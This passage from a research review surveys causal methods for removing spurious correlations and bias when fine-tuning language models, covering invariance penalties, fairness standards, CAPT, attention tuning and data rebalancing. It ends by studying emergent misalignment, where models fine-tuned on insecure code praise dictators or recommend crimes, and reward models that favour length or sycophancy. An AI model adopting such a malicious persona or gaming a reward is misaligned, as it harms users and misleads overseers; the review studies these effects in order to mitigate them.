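Either penalty would detect the classifier that added 0.2 for every woman, which the variance term in Causal-Debias missed. But the conditional penalty needs large batches because it divides each batch into four groups. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024 texts. A batch of 32 would average eight texts per group, with fewer in the rare groups.

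### Experiments with the right and the wrong penalty

They fine-tuned BERT with each penalty at a range of strengths. For the first test, they added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words in Amazon clothing reviews, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy", and made the suffix predictive of the star rating. They then switched the suffix in each test review and counted how many predicted ratings changed.

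Reviewers write to explain their rating, so the conditional penalty is the right one here. It reduced the changes to 1.4% with little loss of accuracy. The marginal penalty reduced them only to 2.8% at best, and strong versions of it made the classifier very inaccurate. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the suffix agreed with the rating in 30% of the training reviews, and on such data no classifier can satisfy f ⫫ Z and be right more than 80% of the time.

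The next test used real sentiment, approximated by star ratings, as the unwanted attribute. One task was to predict whether readers had found a review helpful (58,393 training reviews), where the text causes the label. The other was to predict whether the product was tagged as clothing (157,616 reviews), where the type of product shapes the text. Veitch and colleagues swapped positive adjectives for negative ones, and vice versa, and measured how much the predictions changed. The penalty that matched the task's causal direction reduced the change in both tasks, while the marginal penalty increased it on the clothing task.

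They also changed how often sentiment agreed with the label, from 30% of the time in training to as much as 80% in the test sets. On helpfulness, the ordinary classifier did worse than chance when agreement was 80%. Models with the matching penalty did much better, though they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

Veitch and colleagues created the correlation in the helpfulness task artificially, by setting different vote thresholds for favourable and unfavourable reviews. The label therefore depends on the star rating directly instead of through a common cause. Both structures have the same signature, so the test of the penalty is fair, but the test is not evidence that real votes have this structure.

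The natural language inference experiment used MNLI, whose annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, with Z indicating whether a negation word was present. The conditional penalty clearly raised accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst, but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve accuracy on the worst combination. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every sentence pair, so its accuracy on the worst combination was zero.

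Full invariance would be the wrong goal in that experiment, since the right label often depends on "not". The conditional penalty can still help, because a classifier that is always right satisfies f ⫫ Z | Y however much it uses "not".

### When invariance helps on new data

Veitch and colleagues consider new data in which the causal arrows and the share of each label stay the same, and only the confounder or the selection rule changes. They prove that the best invariant classifier on the training data is then also the best invariant classifier on the new data, if any one of these holds:

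- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, there is selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The text causes the label, there is confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and X⊥ and the confounder have additive effects on the label.

When the label causes the text, the result follows from Bayes' rule:

P(Y | X⊥) ∝ P(X⊥ | Y) · P(Y).

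Critics who give the same rating produce the same X⊥ whatever the mix of genres, and the share of each rating is fixed by assumption, so neither factor changes. The additivity condition rules out cases where, for example, detail makes a book review more helpful but makes no difference to a clothing review. In such cases, the value of detail would depend on the mix of products, which cannot be learned from the training data for a new site.

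Even the best invariant classifier can perform worse than one that isn't invariant. A phrase such as "I laughed all the way through" might occur only in favourable reviews of comedies. It would be good evidence of a high rating under any mix of genres, but an invariant classifier must ignore it because the phrase would disappear if the film were a thriller. Invariance gives the best worst-case performance when no feature of this kind carries extra information and each value of the attribute (here, genre) occurs with more than one label.

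### Why independence is not enough

A classifier can satisfy the right signature and still respond to the attribute, because the signature describes groups of texts, whereas counterfactual invariance concerns each text. Veitch and colleagues add that a signature can fail to detect a real effect if the training data lack some values of Z, or if the graph omits a common cause of Z and the text.

Fawkes and Evans (2023) use a binary example in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* to show how large the gap can be. For film reviews, the example could be a classifier that outputs "positive" for the female version and "negative" for the male version of half the texts, and does the reverse for the other half. Each gender gets 50% positive predictions, so the output is independent of gender, yet swapping the gender changes every prediction. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions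 puts a lower limit on the share of predictions that stay the same after a swap.

Their formulas do limit how many predictions can change if the rate of negative predictions is also known. If both groups get negative predictions at rate p, at least |1 − 2p| of the predictions stay the same. That minimum is zero for p = 0.5 but 80% for p = 0.1. When the rating comes first, the same reasoning applies within each label. If the classifier is right about 95% of the positive reviews in each group, at least 90% of those predictions stay the same. The kind of cancellation in the example can therefore affect only a small share of an accurate classifier's predictions, which may partly explain why the penalties worked well in practice.

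Fawkes and Evans also prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant classifiers are those that use nothing Z affects. If gender affects every feature of a text at least slightly, only a constant prediction is invariant. The result concerns exact invariance, and a developer would usually accept a classifier that changes one prediction in a hundred. Still, it is a good reason to run a swap test after training instead of treating a low MMD as proof of invariance.

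### Demographic parity or equalized odds?

If Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, which means a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. Demographic parity, f ⫫ Z, requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group. Equalized odds, f ⫫ Z | Y, requires that rate to be the same across groups among people with the same true label. These two standards are usually incompatible. By the theorem, counterfactual fairness implies equalized odds when the label causes the text. It implies demographic parity when the text causes the label and Z and the label are associated only through confounding. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether counterfactual fairness should be the basic standard.

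*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends this to a third standard, calibration, which requires that people with the same prediction be equally likely to have the label, whatever their group. Anthis and Veitch tested three kinds of bias on census income data with a simulated protected group. Each row gives the gaps between groups for a counterfactually fair predictor.

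| Source of the bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the recorded label that depend on the group | −0.001 | 0.091 | −0.816 |
| Selection that depends on the label and the group | 0.132 | −0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection that depends on the predictors and the group | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In each row, only the standard that matches the graph is close to zero. An auditor who checked demographic parity in the second case would wrongly conclude that a fair predictor was biased. With biased labels, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%).

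Anthis and Veitch go further than the original theorem, claiming that in these graphs a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it meets the matching standard. This assumes faithfulness, meaning that causal effects never cancel out exactly. The classifier that favours women in half the texts and men in the other half violates this assumption. Faithfulness is often reasonable for natural processes, but harder to accept for a model trained with an independence penalty, because effects that cancel out would satisfy the penalty just as well as no effects.

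The theorem also applies to the occupation task, where training on gender-swapped biographies left a gap in true positive rates. People write biographies to describe the job they already have, so an invariant classifier should satisfy equalized odds. The remaining gap suggests that gender affects more of a biography than the swapped words, or that the graph leaves out another link between gender and the text.

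### Which way does the arrow run in SST-2?

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, suggest checking whether the text or the label came first, and whether the later one was based on the earlier one. They class review sentiment as a task where the label causes the text, but note that in a similar task, identifying a writer's intention, the direction reverses if other people read the text and add the labels.

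To build the dataset behind SST-2, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, took film-review sentences whose original labels reflected each reviewer's overall verdict and had three crowdworkers rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. The text therefore causes the SST-2 labels, even though the reviewer's verdict caused the text.

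The direction of causation is less clear in datasets that use the reviewer's own star ratings. In *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out that some people rate first and then justify the rating, while others reach a rating by writing. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) estimated that the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. They assumed that a considered rating, which follows the text, matches the average sentiment of the sentences, while an impulsive one, which precedes the text, matches the strongest and last sentences. This test is weak because it assigns every review to the closer pattern and nobody knows the true order.

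Each reading of SST-2 leads to a different requirement:

| Reading | Possible source of the link between gender and label | What an invariant classifier satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Some genres have both more women and better ratings | f ⫫ Z given the label |
| The text causes the label | Lenient annotators happened to get more sentences about women | f ⫫ Z |
| A hidden opinion causes both | Some genres have both more women and better-liked films | f ⫫ Z given the opinion |

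The middle row has the right direction for SST-2 but an unlikely confounder, because Socher and colleagues gave annotators phrases drawn at random from the whole set. If gender and label are correlated in SST-2, the more likely reason is that critics use kinder words in reviews that mention women. Veitch and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that X⊥ is independent of Z, and they acknowledge that their method discards too much information when the assumption fails. The marginal penalty would then force the 400 errors in the earlier example.

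The conditional penalty is safer, but only if the labels are accurate. Suppose the opinion is favourable in 90% of reviews that mention a woman and 10% of other reviews, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that reads every opinion perfectly would then predict "positive" for 99% of the positively labelled reviews that mention a woman, but for only 50% of the other positively labelled reviews. It would be penalised for this difference as if it were biased. The same calculation applies if annotators misread 10% of the sentences.

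For gendered words, a developer can avoid choosing a penalty by adding a copy of every sentence with those words swapped. Gender is then unrelated to both the wording and the label, so an invariant classifier satisfies both conditions. The data that Causal-Debias builds has this advantage, but only for the words on the list. The direction of causation matters most for attributes such as genre or sentiment, which a simple swap can't change.

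### Learning causal representations from one dataset

The MMD penalties need a record of Z for every training text. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, try to do without one, and without the several environments that invariant risk minimisation needs. They assume that the text causes the label and that a hidden confounder U affects both. Ordinary fine-tuning learns

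P(y | x) = Σ P(y | u, x) · P(u | x).

The factor P(u | x) changes when, for example, Amazon reviews go from mostly positive to mostly negative. Yu and colleagues aim to estimate P(y | do(x)) instead, which replaces P(u | x) with P(u).

The data alone cannot determine that quantity, so they add assumptions. They treat the frozen pretrained model and the fine-tuned model as two views of the same text. They assume that whatever the views share comes from a stable causal factor C, and that a change of environment affects only a spurious part of the fine-tuned view. They also extract low-level features Φ from the word embeddings and assume that Φ affects the label only through C.

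Training combines the task loss with a term that makes the estimates of C from the two views agree and another that stops C from becoming the same for every text. For each text, the method then keeps C, borrows Φ from other texts in the batch 20 times, and averages the predictions:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | Φ′, C) · P(Φ′).

They tested this on BERT with two kinds of planted marker: the suffixes from Veitch and colleagues' experiment and tags naming Amazon or Yelp. The marker followed its usual pattern in 90% of the training texts and in a falling share of the test texts. The table gives F1 scores, which are close to accuracy on balanced data. Weight averaging, a general technique, averages the model's weights from several points in training.

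| Marker follows the training pattern in | 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes (Amazon), ordinary fine-tuning | 92.4 | 70.8 | 49.3 |
| Suffixes (Amazon), weight averaging | 92.2 | 75.8 | 59.8 |
| Suffixes (Amazon), causal fine-tuning | 92.4 | 74.3 | 56.4 |
| Platform tags, ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Platform tags, weight averaging | 91.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 |
| Platform tags, causal fine-tuning | 90.6 | 70.1 | 49.2 |

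Causal fine-tuning clearly beats ordinary fine-tuning when the pattern reverses, but it still relies heavily on the marker. Weight averaging, which uses no causal graph, does better than causal fine-tuning on the suffixes and nearly as well on the tags. When Yu and colleagues made the suffixes four or eight times as strong, causal fine-tuning beat weight averaging by at most 1.3 points. Causal fine-tuning's lead over ordinary fine-tuning disappeared at about 7,000 training texts per class.

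The results don't fit the graph well. If a change of environment affected only the fine-tuned view, a classifier using Φ alone would do equally well on every test set. On the platform tags, its score fell from 89.8 to 12.6, so Φ had evidently picked up the marker. Yu and colleagues say they deliberately planted the markers to violate their assumptions, and they present the graph as a guide to designing the loss, not as a description of language. The averaging step is also puzzling because, in the published algorithm, the final classifier trains on the borrowed Φ′. This carries no information about the text's own label, so the classifier should learn to rely on it little, if at all. Any benefit may come from the added noise.

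The comparison between the two views seems to matter. When Yu and colleagues replaced the frozen view with a second copy of the fine-tuned one, the lowest score on the platform tags dropped from 49.2 to 37.2, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The frozen model had never learned to link the tags with a label, so agreement with it discourages shortcuts that come from the new data. A gender stereotype from pretraining would probably appear in both views, and the method would then count it as part of the stable factor C.

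## How are causal interventions used when fine-tuning large generative models?

Researchers have applied causal interventions to generative models by rewriting the training text, steering the model's attention or correcting the reward signal. Most of this work targets faulty reasoning and dataset shortcuts. The three main methods for fine-tuning date from 2025, and their developers tested none of them on social stereotypes.

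### From labels to written answers

A film-review classifier outputs one probability per review, so a developer can compare its outputs for the "he" and "she" versions of a review. A generative model writes a sequence of words, often with several steps of reasoning before the answer, and ordinary fine-tuning scores every word. An unwanted association can enter at any step. Two equally good responses may also share few words, so a penalty on the difference between them is harder to define.

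The spurious feature is also harder to list. Gui and Ji distinguish an entity, such as "alarm", from an event, such as "the alarm is set". They suggest that a prompt about someone getting lung cancer can bias a model towards an answer about smoking. A list of word pairs like "he" and "she" could not cover all such events.

Training a model to reason in writing can weaken these shortcuts. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, found that reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers reduced spurious correlations in models' reasoning. But written reasoning can still follow familiar wording instead of logic. *CausalFlip* (2026) tested this with causal questions that models can't answer correctly by matching familiar wording. Distracting text harmed models trained to write out every step more than it harmed models that learned to work without written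 steps as training gradually hid them.

### Replacing events with letters

Gui and Ji call their method causality-aware post-training (CAPT). Their causal graph treats the subject matter of a question as irrelevant to its logic, so they remove the subject matter before the model learns from the question:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads a training question with its reasoning and marks the events. Two or three worked examples, which a model drafted and people corrected, show it what to mark.
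2. It replaces each event with a numbered placeholder throughout the text. An automatic check repeats this step until no marked event is left in words.
3. The developer assigns each placeholder a random capital letter.
4. The developer fine-tunes a smaller model on the lettered reasoning and answers.
5. Every new question goes through the same conversion before the smaller model answers it.

The alarm question from earlier is one of their worked examples. In the full version, the husband also affects his wife, who affects the alarm.

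Suppose the husband becomes K, the wife D and the alarm R. The question now states that K affects D and R, that D affects R, and that R = 1 has a probability of 42% when K = 0 and 51% when K = 1. It asks whether K = 1 makes R = 1 more likely. The reasoning in the training example extracts the graph and identifies the quantity to calculate, which is the average effect of K on R:

P(R = 1 | do(K = 1)) − P(R = 1 | do(K = 0)).

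No arrow points into K, so there is no backdoor path, and each of these probabilities equals the observed one. D is a mediator, so its contribution is part of the total effect, and we don't adjust for it. The effect is 0.51 − 0.42 = 0.09, which is positive, so the answer is yes.

Assigning the letters at random prevents a new shortcut. If the first event were always A, the model could learn to associate A with a particular role. When Gui and Ji assigned letters in alphabetical order, the model improved faster at first but ended up significantly less accurate.

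### Results with 100 training examples

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on common-sense questions from PrOntoQA or CLadder, then tested it on the three versions of each dataset described earlier. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on 100 examples. GPT-4o was not fine-tuned but wrote out its reasoning.

| | PrOntoQA, common sense | PrOntoQA, swapped | PrOntoQA, random strings | CLadder, common sense | CLadder, swapped | CLadder, random strings |
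|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, answers only | 99.8 | 61.5 | 71.3 | 67.6 | 60.1 | 55.6 |
| Ordinary, with reasoning | 99.5 | 70.8 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| CAPT, answers only | 89.0 | 83.8 | 88.8 | 67.2 | 64.4 | 63.6 |
| CAPT, with reasoning | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 72.4 |

The PrOntoQA results are the best evidence for the method. Ordinary fine-tuning gave nearly perfect accuracy on common-sense puzzles, but only 61.5% on swapped ones. A model can answer a common-sense puzzle about whether 127 is a real number from general knowledge instead of the stated rules, so training reinforces that shortcut. More data did not help. With 90% of the dataset used for training, the ordinary answer-only model scored 58.0% on swapped puzzles, while the CAPT version scored 91.5%.

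CAPT with reasoning did less well against GPT-4o. It led by at most 2.3 points on PrOntoQA and was behind on CLadder's random strings, where GPT-4o reached 74.4% with a few worked examples in its prompt. The smaller model also relied on GPT-4o-mini to convert every test question.

On CLadder, the advantage disappeared with more data. After training with reasoning on 90% of the dataset, the ordinary model scored 95.4%, 95.7% and 88.1% on the three versions, and the CAPT model scored 93.1%, 94.6% and 88.6%. The method helped the model learn more efficiently from a few examples, but there was little bias from names for it to remove.

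CLadder may not measure causal reasoning. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that the program that generates CLadder's questions leaves simple patterns in them. One can answer many questions about average effects by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. This works for the alarm question, because 51 is more than 42 and the question asks about an increase. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% accuracy across all question types from superficial features of the text.

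Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, which Gui and Ji had used. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples raised its accuracy from 52.1% to more than 80%. When they removed the background and the causal graph from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Clarke and colleagues cite Gui and Ji among researchers who drew stronger conclusions from CLadder than its developers did. Replacing names with letters leaves the numerical patterns in place, and may make them easier to learn from 100 examples because less of the text varies.

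Other kinds of post-training can also produce high scores on causal questions. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports 93.5% on another benchmark, CaLM, for a 14-billion-parameter model. The training problems came from randomly generated causal graphs, and reinforcement learning worked better than imitating sample answers. Because the benchmarks differ, this score is weak evidence about whether CAPT would have done better or worse.

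### Is the event marking unbiased?

CAPT assumes that a pretrained model can identify the events in a question without bias, even if it can't answer the question without bias. Gui and Ji defend this by saying that CAPT lowers accuracy on common-sense questions by no more than 3%. But in their own results with 100 training examples, CAPT's accuracy on common-sense PrOntoQA puzzles was 10.8 points lower than that of ordinary answer-only training, and 12 points lower when both models trained on reasoning. The 3% limit holds for PrOntoQA only when the model trains on most of the dataset.

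Comparing CAPT's own scores on common-sense and swapped puzzles is a better measure of marking errors than that drop, because the ordinary model can get common-sense puzzles right by using the shortcut. If the marking were perfect, both kinds of puzzle would contain only random letters, and the smaller model could not distinguish them. After training on most of the data with reasoning, it scored 99.5% on common-sense puzzles and 93.0% on swapped ones. The scores are all multiples of a quarter of a point, which suggests about 400 puzzles per set. With that many, the gap is too large to be chance.

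GPT-4o-mini may make more marking mistakes when a puzzle contradicts common sense, which is the bias the method assumes is absent. The swapped puzzles might also differ in structure from the originals. People could find out which is true by checking the marked events in a sample from each set.

Marking can go wrong even in a simple case. One worked example gives "real number" and "real" different symbols. The original question is whether 127 is "not real", but the converted question uses the symbol for "real number". The converted reasoning then makes an invalid step, equivalent to concluding that A is an F because every F is a J. The final answer happens to be the same, but human correction didn't remove the mistake. The marking prompt also requires the reasoning along with the question. A new question has no reasoning yet, and Gui and Ji don't explain what replaces it.

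### When the word carries meaning

CAPT could plausibly reduce some social bias. In the earlier sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he is highly recommended", a developer could replace the occupations to get "K hired M because he is highly recommended". This removes the word that could trigger a stereotype about secretaries but keeps the words that suggest "he" refers to M. The developer would have to replace only the people, because if "is highly recommended" also became a letter, as an event would in CLadder, the sentence would lose that evidence too.

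Sometimes a model needs the occupation to answer correctly. The person mentioned first is the one operating in "The surgeon spoke to the patient before he operated", but not in "The patient spoke to the surgeon before he operated". When letters replace the nouns, both sentences become "K spoke to M before he operated", so no model could tell them apart. The same problem arises with the earlier question about a hijab in a shop that bans headwear. In a film review, the events a critic describes may themselves convey the verdict.

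CAPT is also harder to use for free writing. A developer could have a model write a reference letter about "K" and put the name back afterwards, because the marking step records what each letter stands for. This could work for a name or a pronoun, but if the candidate's job is also replaced, the model can't write anything useful about it. Gui and Ji acknowledge that CAPT may suppress useful context and that they developed it for questions with two possible answers. It is best suited to tasks where the developer knows in advance that the replaced words don't matter.

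### Training attention towards causal words

Causal Attention Tuning (CAT) keeps the original words in the training text and tries to change how much attention the model gives to each of them. An assistant model marks which earlier words should determine each important word (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *CAT*). In one arithmetic problem, people are 659 feet into a 762-foot-deep cave, and the assistant model links the answer, the "103" feet that remain, to those two distances.

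Let Cᵢ be the average attention that position i gives to the marked words, and let Nᵢ be the average it gives to the others, both averaged over all the model's layers and attention heads. The extra loss is

attention loss = Σ max(0, α − Cᵢ / Nᵢ),

and training minimises the usual next-word loss plus γ times this one. If α is 0.3 and marked words receive 0.01 on average while others receive 0.05, the ratio is 0.2 and the loss is 0.1. Once the ratio reaches 0.3, the loss is zero. The weight γ shrinks with each pass over the data.

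Han and colleagues found that values of α between 0.05 and 0.35 usually worked best. These values are low enough that marked words can receive less attention than the average unmarked word without penalty. Low values may work best partly because models often give a lot of attention to words with little meaning, which raises Nᵢ. The loss therefore keeps attention to causal words from falling too low, but it doesn't directly stop the model from using spurious words.

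They tested CAT on an artificial task in which a model predicts cancer risk from eight numbers. The risk is high if

1.2 × smoking + 0.7 × weight − exercise ≥ 7.2.

In the training data, clothing size always equals weight, and yellow fingers and hormone level are fixed multiples of smoking and exercise, rounded down. These links are absent from the shifted test data. The training data doesn't show whether weight or clothing size causes the risk, so that information has to come from the marked words. A harder version has 14 variables and requires a number from 0 to 100 as the answer.

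| Accuracy (%) | Same pattern, ordinary | Same pattern, CAT | Shifted, ordinary | Shifted, CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 400 examples | 90.5 | 94.0 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| Llama 8B, 800 examples | 93.3 | 93.5 | 64.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 8B, 1,600 examples | 96.0 | 96.8 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| Llama 8B, harder version | 57.8 | 61.4 | 49.6 | 58.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, harder version | 56.6 | 62.5 | 25.4 | 55.9 |

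Han and colleagues emphasise the rise from 64.5% to 90.5%, but it depends on an unusually bad run of ordinary training. With half as much data or twice as much, ordinary training scored at least 86% on the shifted test, and CAT added three points or less. They used a single random seed throughout. They also tuned α on the eight-number task without listing a separate validation set for it, so some of the gain may come from choosing the best of several runs.

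The harder version gives stronger evidence. CAT improved every model's accuracy on its shifted test, although Qwen gained only 7.4 points when the researchers used LoRA instead of training all the weights. Accuracy on the arithmetic and science questions rose by an average of 1.6 points but fell slightly on some datasets.

A developer could apply CAT to film reviews by marking the evaluative words and leaving the pronouns unmarked, though Han and colleagues didn't try this. They warn that someone could misuse the method to add bias, for example by exaggerating a spurious factor, and that even well-meaning experts could lead the assistant to introduce biases absent from the training data. The choice of marked words has the same role as the word lists in Causal-Debias, but a mistake is harder to notice because it is spread over thousands of automatic annotations.

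### Rebalancing the training data automatically

CAPT and CAT require a person to show a model what counts as an event or a cause. In *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to find the spurious features automatically. They fine-tune Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the original data, then use one of their earlier methods to identify and describe features the model relies on. The main feature was the presence of negative words for sentiment, word overlap for inference and for judging whether two sentences have the same meaning, and how well known a person or place was for general questions.

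They then rewrite training examples until the feature gives no information about the answer. The information gain of a feature B about an answer Y is

IG(Y, B) = H(Y) − H(Y | B),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the earlier set of 1,000 film reviews, half are positive, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing whether a review mentions a woman leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. Removing the mention from 400 of the positive reviews would leave 50 positive and 50 negative reviews that mention a woman, and 450 of each that don't. The gain would then be zero.

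Sun and colleagues calculate the smallest number of rewrites that balances the data, 400 in this example. Llama rewrites the texts, with instructions to change the feature and otherwise preserve the meaning. To add a negation to a positive review, for example, it can change "remembering" to "cannot forget". The researchers check most rewrites with a word list or an overlap calculation, and Llama retries up to three times if a rewrite fails. For fame, however, the biased model itself classifies the new person or place as well known or not.

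After this, ordinary fine-tuning is enough. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama and of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on the data Llama had rewritten.

| | Llama, original data | Llama, rebalanced | Gemma, original data | Gemma, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference, used in training) | 84.3 | 83.8 | 76.2 | 75.7 |
| SNLI (inference, new dataset) | 71.2 | 75.2 | 63.6 | 65.8 |
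| HANS (inference, misleading overlap) | 69.4 | 72.3 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| PAWS (same meaning, misleading overlap) | 62.2 | 65.3 | 57.1 | 60.5 |
| IMDB (sentiment, new dataset) | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44.7 | 52.8 | 24.1 | 27.3 |

The gains on new inference data and on misleading word overlap are modest but larger than the variation between three runs, and they carry over to a second model. Sentiment barely improved, perhaps because accuracy was already above 95%. The largest gain is on TruthfulQA, which has no obvious connection to word overlap. Making the answers less dependent on fame may have helped, but confirming this would require an experiment that rebalanced only the general questions.

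As with word overlap, balancing negation doesn't remove it, so the model can still learn that "cannot forget" is positive. This is a weakness for social bias, because a gendered word could be uninformative on its own but still predict the answer when combined with an occupation.

The search found one feature close to social bias, nationality, in the list for general questions. But Sun and colleagues rebalanced only the first feature listed for each task, which for general questions was fame. The search also works only on tasks with standard answers, so they left the open-ended conversations in their training data unchanged. The search therefore cannot yet find stereotypes in stories or advice.

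### Correcting the reward, or only the prompt

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to earn high rewards from it. If people tended to choose longer responses, the reward model may learn to favour length itself. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the reasoning of Veitch and colleagues by training the reward to be statistically independent of length, since it is hard to write the 50-word counterfactual of a 100-word response. As before, independence doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the causal and non-causal parts of the reward model's representation, and reports that rewards became less sensitive to length and to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing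 Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit the reward model without retraining it. They find the neurons most strongly correlated with five features of style, including length and bold text, and hold these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. On pairs where the shorter response was better, this raised one reward model's accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while subtracting points for length raised it to 85.1%. However, a Llama model trained on the edited model's preferences won 51.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, against 49.7% without the edit and 46.9% with the length penalty.

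Causal prompting leaves all the weights unchanged, so a stereotype in them would remain and could affect any answer the model gives without this procedure. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a hidden confounder from pretraining affects both the prompt X and the answer A, but not the written reasoning R through which X affects A. Front-door adjustment then gives the effect of X without measuring the confounder: P(A | do(X)) = Σ P(r | X) · Σ P(A | r, x) · P(x), with the first sum over r and the second over x. In practice, the model writes many lines of reasoning, an algorithm groups similar ones, and the model revises one from each group with the help of corrected examples. A vote that gives more weight to larger groups then decides the answer. Compared with ordinary voting, this raised Llama 3's accuracy on deliberately altered sentiment questions from 73.5%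 to 78.7%, but lowered it from 80.6% to 79.8% on the originals. The assumptions are doubtful, because pretraining presumably affects the reasoning too, and Gui and Ji note that models still rely heavily on the original prompt when they write the answer. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also calls these assumptions strong. Its method chooses between two forms of the adjustment for each task and shortens the reasoning to reduce computation. Both papers test reasoning, question answering and fact checking, and *Causal Prompting* adds sentiment and natural language inference, but neither tests social bias.

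## Can a spurious factor be found and blocked without being named first?

The word lists in Causal-Debias cover only associations that someone thought to list. People would probably not have listed the one that Betley and colleagues found in 2025. Language models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws also gave harmful answers, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes, to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRASP, a method that looks for such a factor in the fine-tuned weights and blocks it without needing a name for it.

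### The curator as a common cause

Their causal graph starts with the person who assembled the training data:

T ← C → S

C is the curator's intent, T is the task, and S is an unwanted trait present throughout the examples. The insecure code came from instructions to hide subtle flaws, as a malicious programmer might. Every example therefore combines the task of writing flawed code with a malicious persona, and the model can't tell the two apart using these data alone.

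The graph doesn't yet explain why the trait spreads to other subjects. For that, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split the model's answers by persona:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, persona) · P(persona | prompt).

A pretrained model answers in a persona that suits the prompt, such as a teacher for a child's question. If all the fine-tuning examples share one persona, training makes that persona more likely for every prompt. Suppose the shared persona is malicious and gives harmful answers 60% of the time. If its probability on everyday questions rises from almost zero to 5%, about 3% of everyday answers become harmful.

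The main evidence for this account is a control experiment by Betley and colleagues. When they kept the flawed code but presented it as teaching material, the misalignment largely disappeared. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) did not find this difference in the answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

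The graph omits the training method, which also matters. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The curator's intent was the same in both cases, but 3.4% of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning.

### Why the strongest direction should be the trait

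The update ΔW that LoRA adds to each weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern maps one direction v in the layer's input to one direction u in the layer's output. The singular value σ is the pattern's strength, and σ₁ is the largest singular value.

GRASP relies on three assumptions about the gradients that build up ΔW:

- **Coherence.** The trait pushes the weights along the same pattern, u_S v_Sᵀ, in every example. Only the size of the push varies.
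- **Task complexity.** The task spreads its push about evenly over r directions. Writing insecure code, for example, includes SQL injection, buffer overflows and hard-coded passwords.
- **Surprise.** The trait's average push, a, is much larger than the task's, m. The pretrained model already knows a good deal about coding but doesn't expect malice in a coding answer, so it has more to learn about the malice.

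Suppose the trait has strength 3 and the task has total size 5. If the task is spread evenly over 25 directions, it has strength 5/√25 = 1 in each, and the trait is the strongest pattern. If the task uses only one direction, it has strength 5 there, and the trait comes second. The surprise assumption as stated rules out this example, but an appendix shows that the trait only has to be much stronger than the task is in any single direction.

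The first theorem puts a lower limit on how well the strongest pattern matches the trait:

|u₁ · u_S| × |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m/(a√r) − (a term that shrinks as the dataset grows).

The left side is 1 for a perfect match. If m is half of a and the task has 25 directions, the lower bound is 0.8, ignoring the last term. With a single task direction, the lower bound is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

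### Fine-tune, extract, retrain

GRASP then works in three stages:

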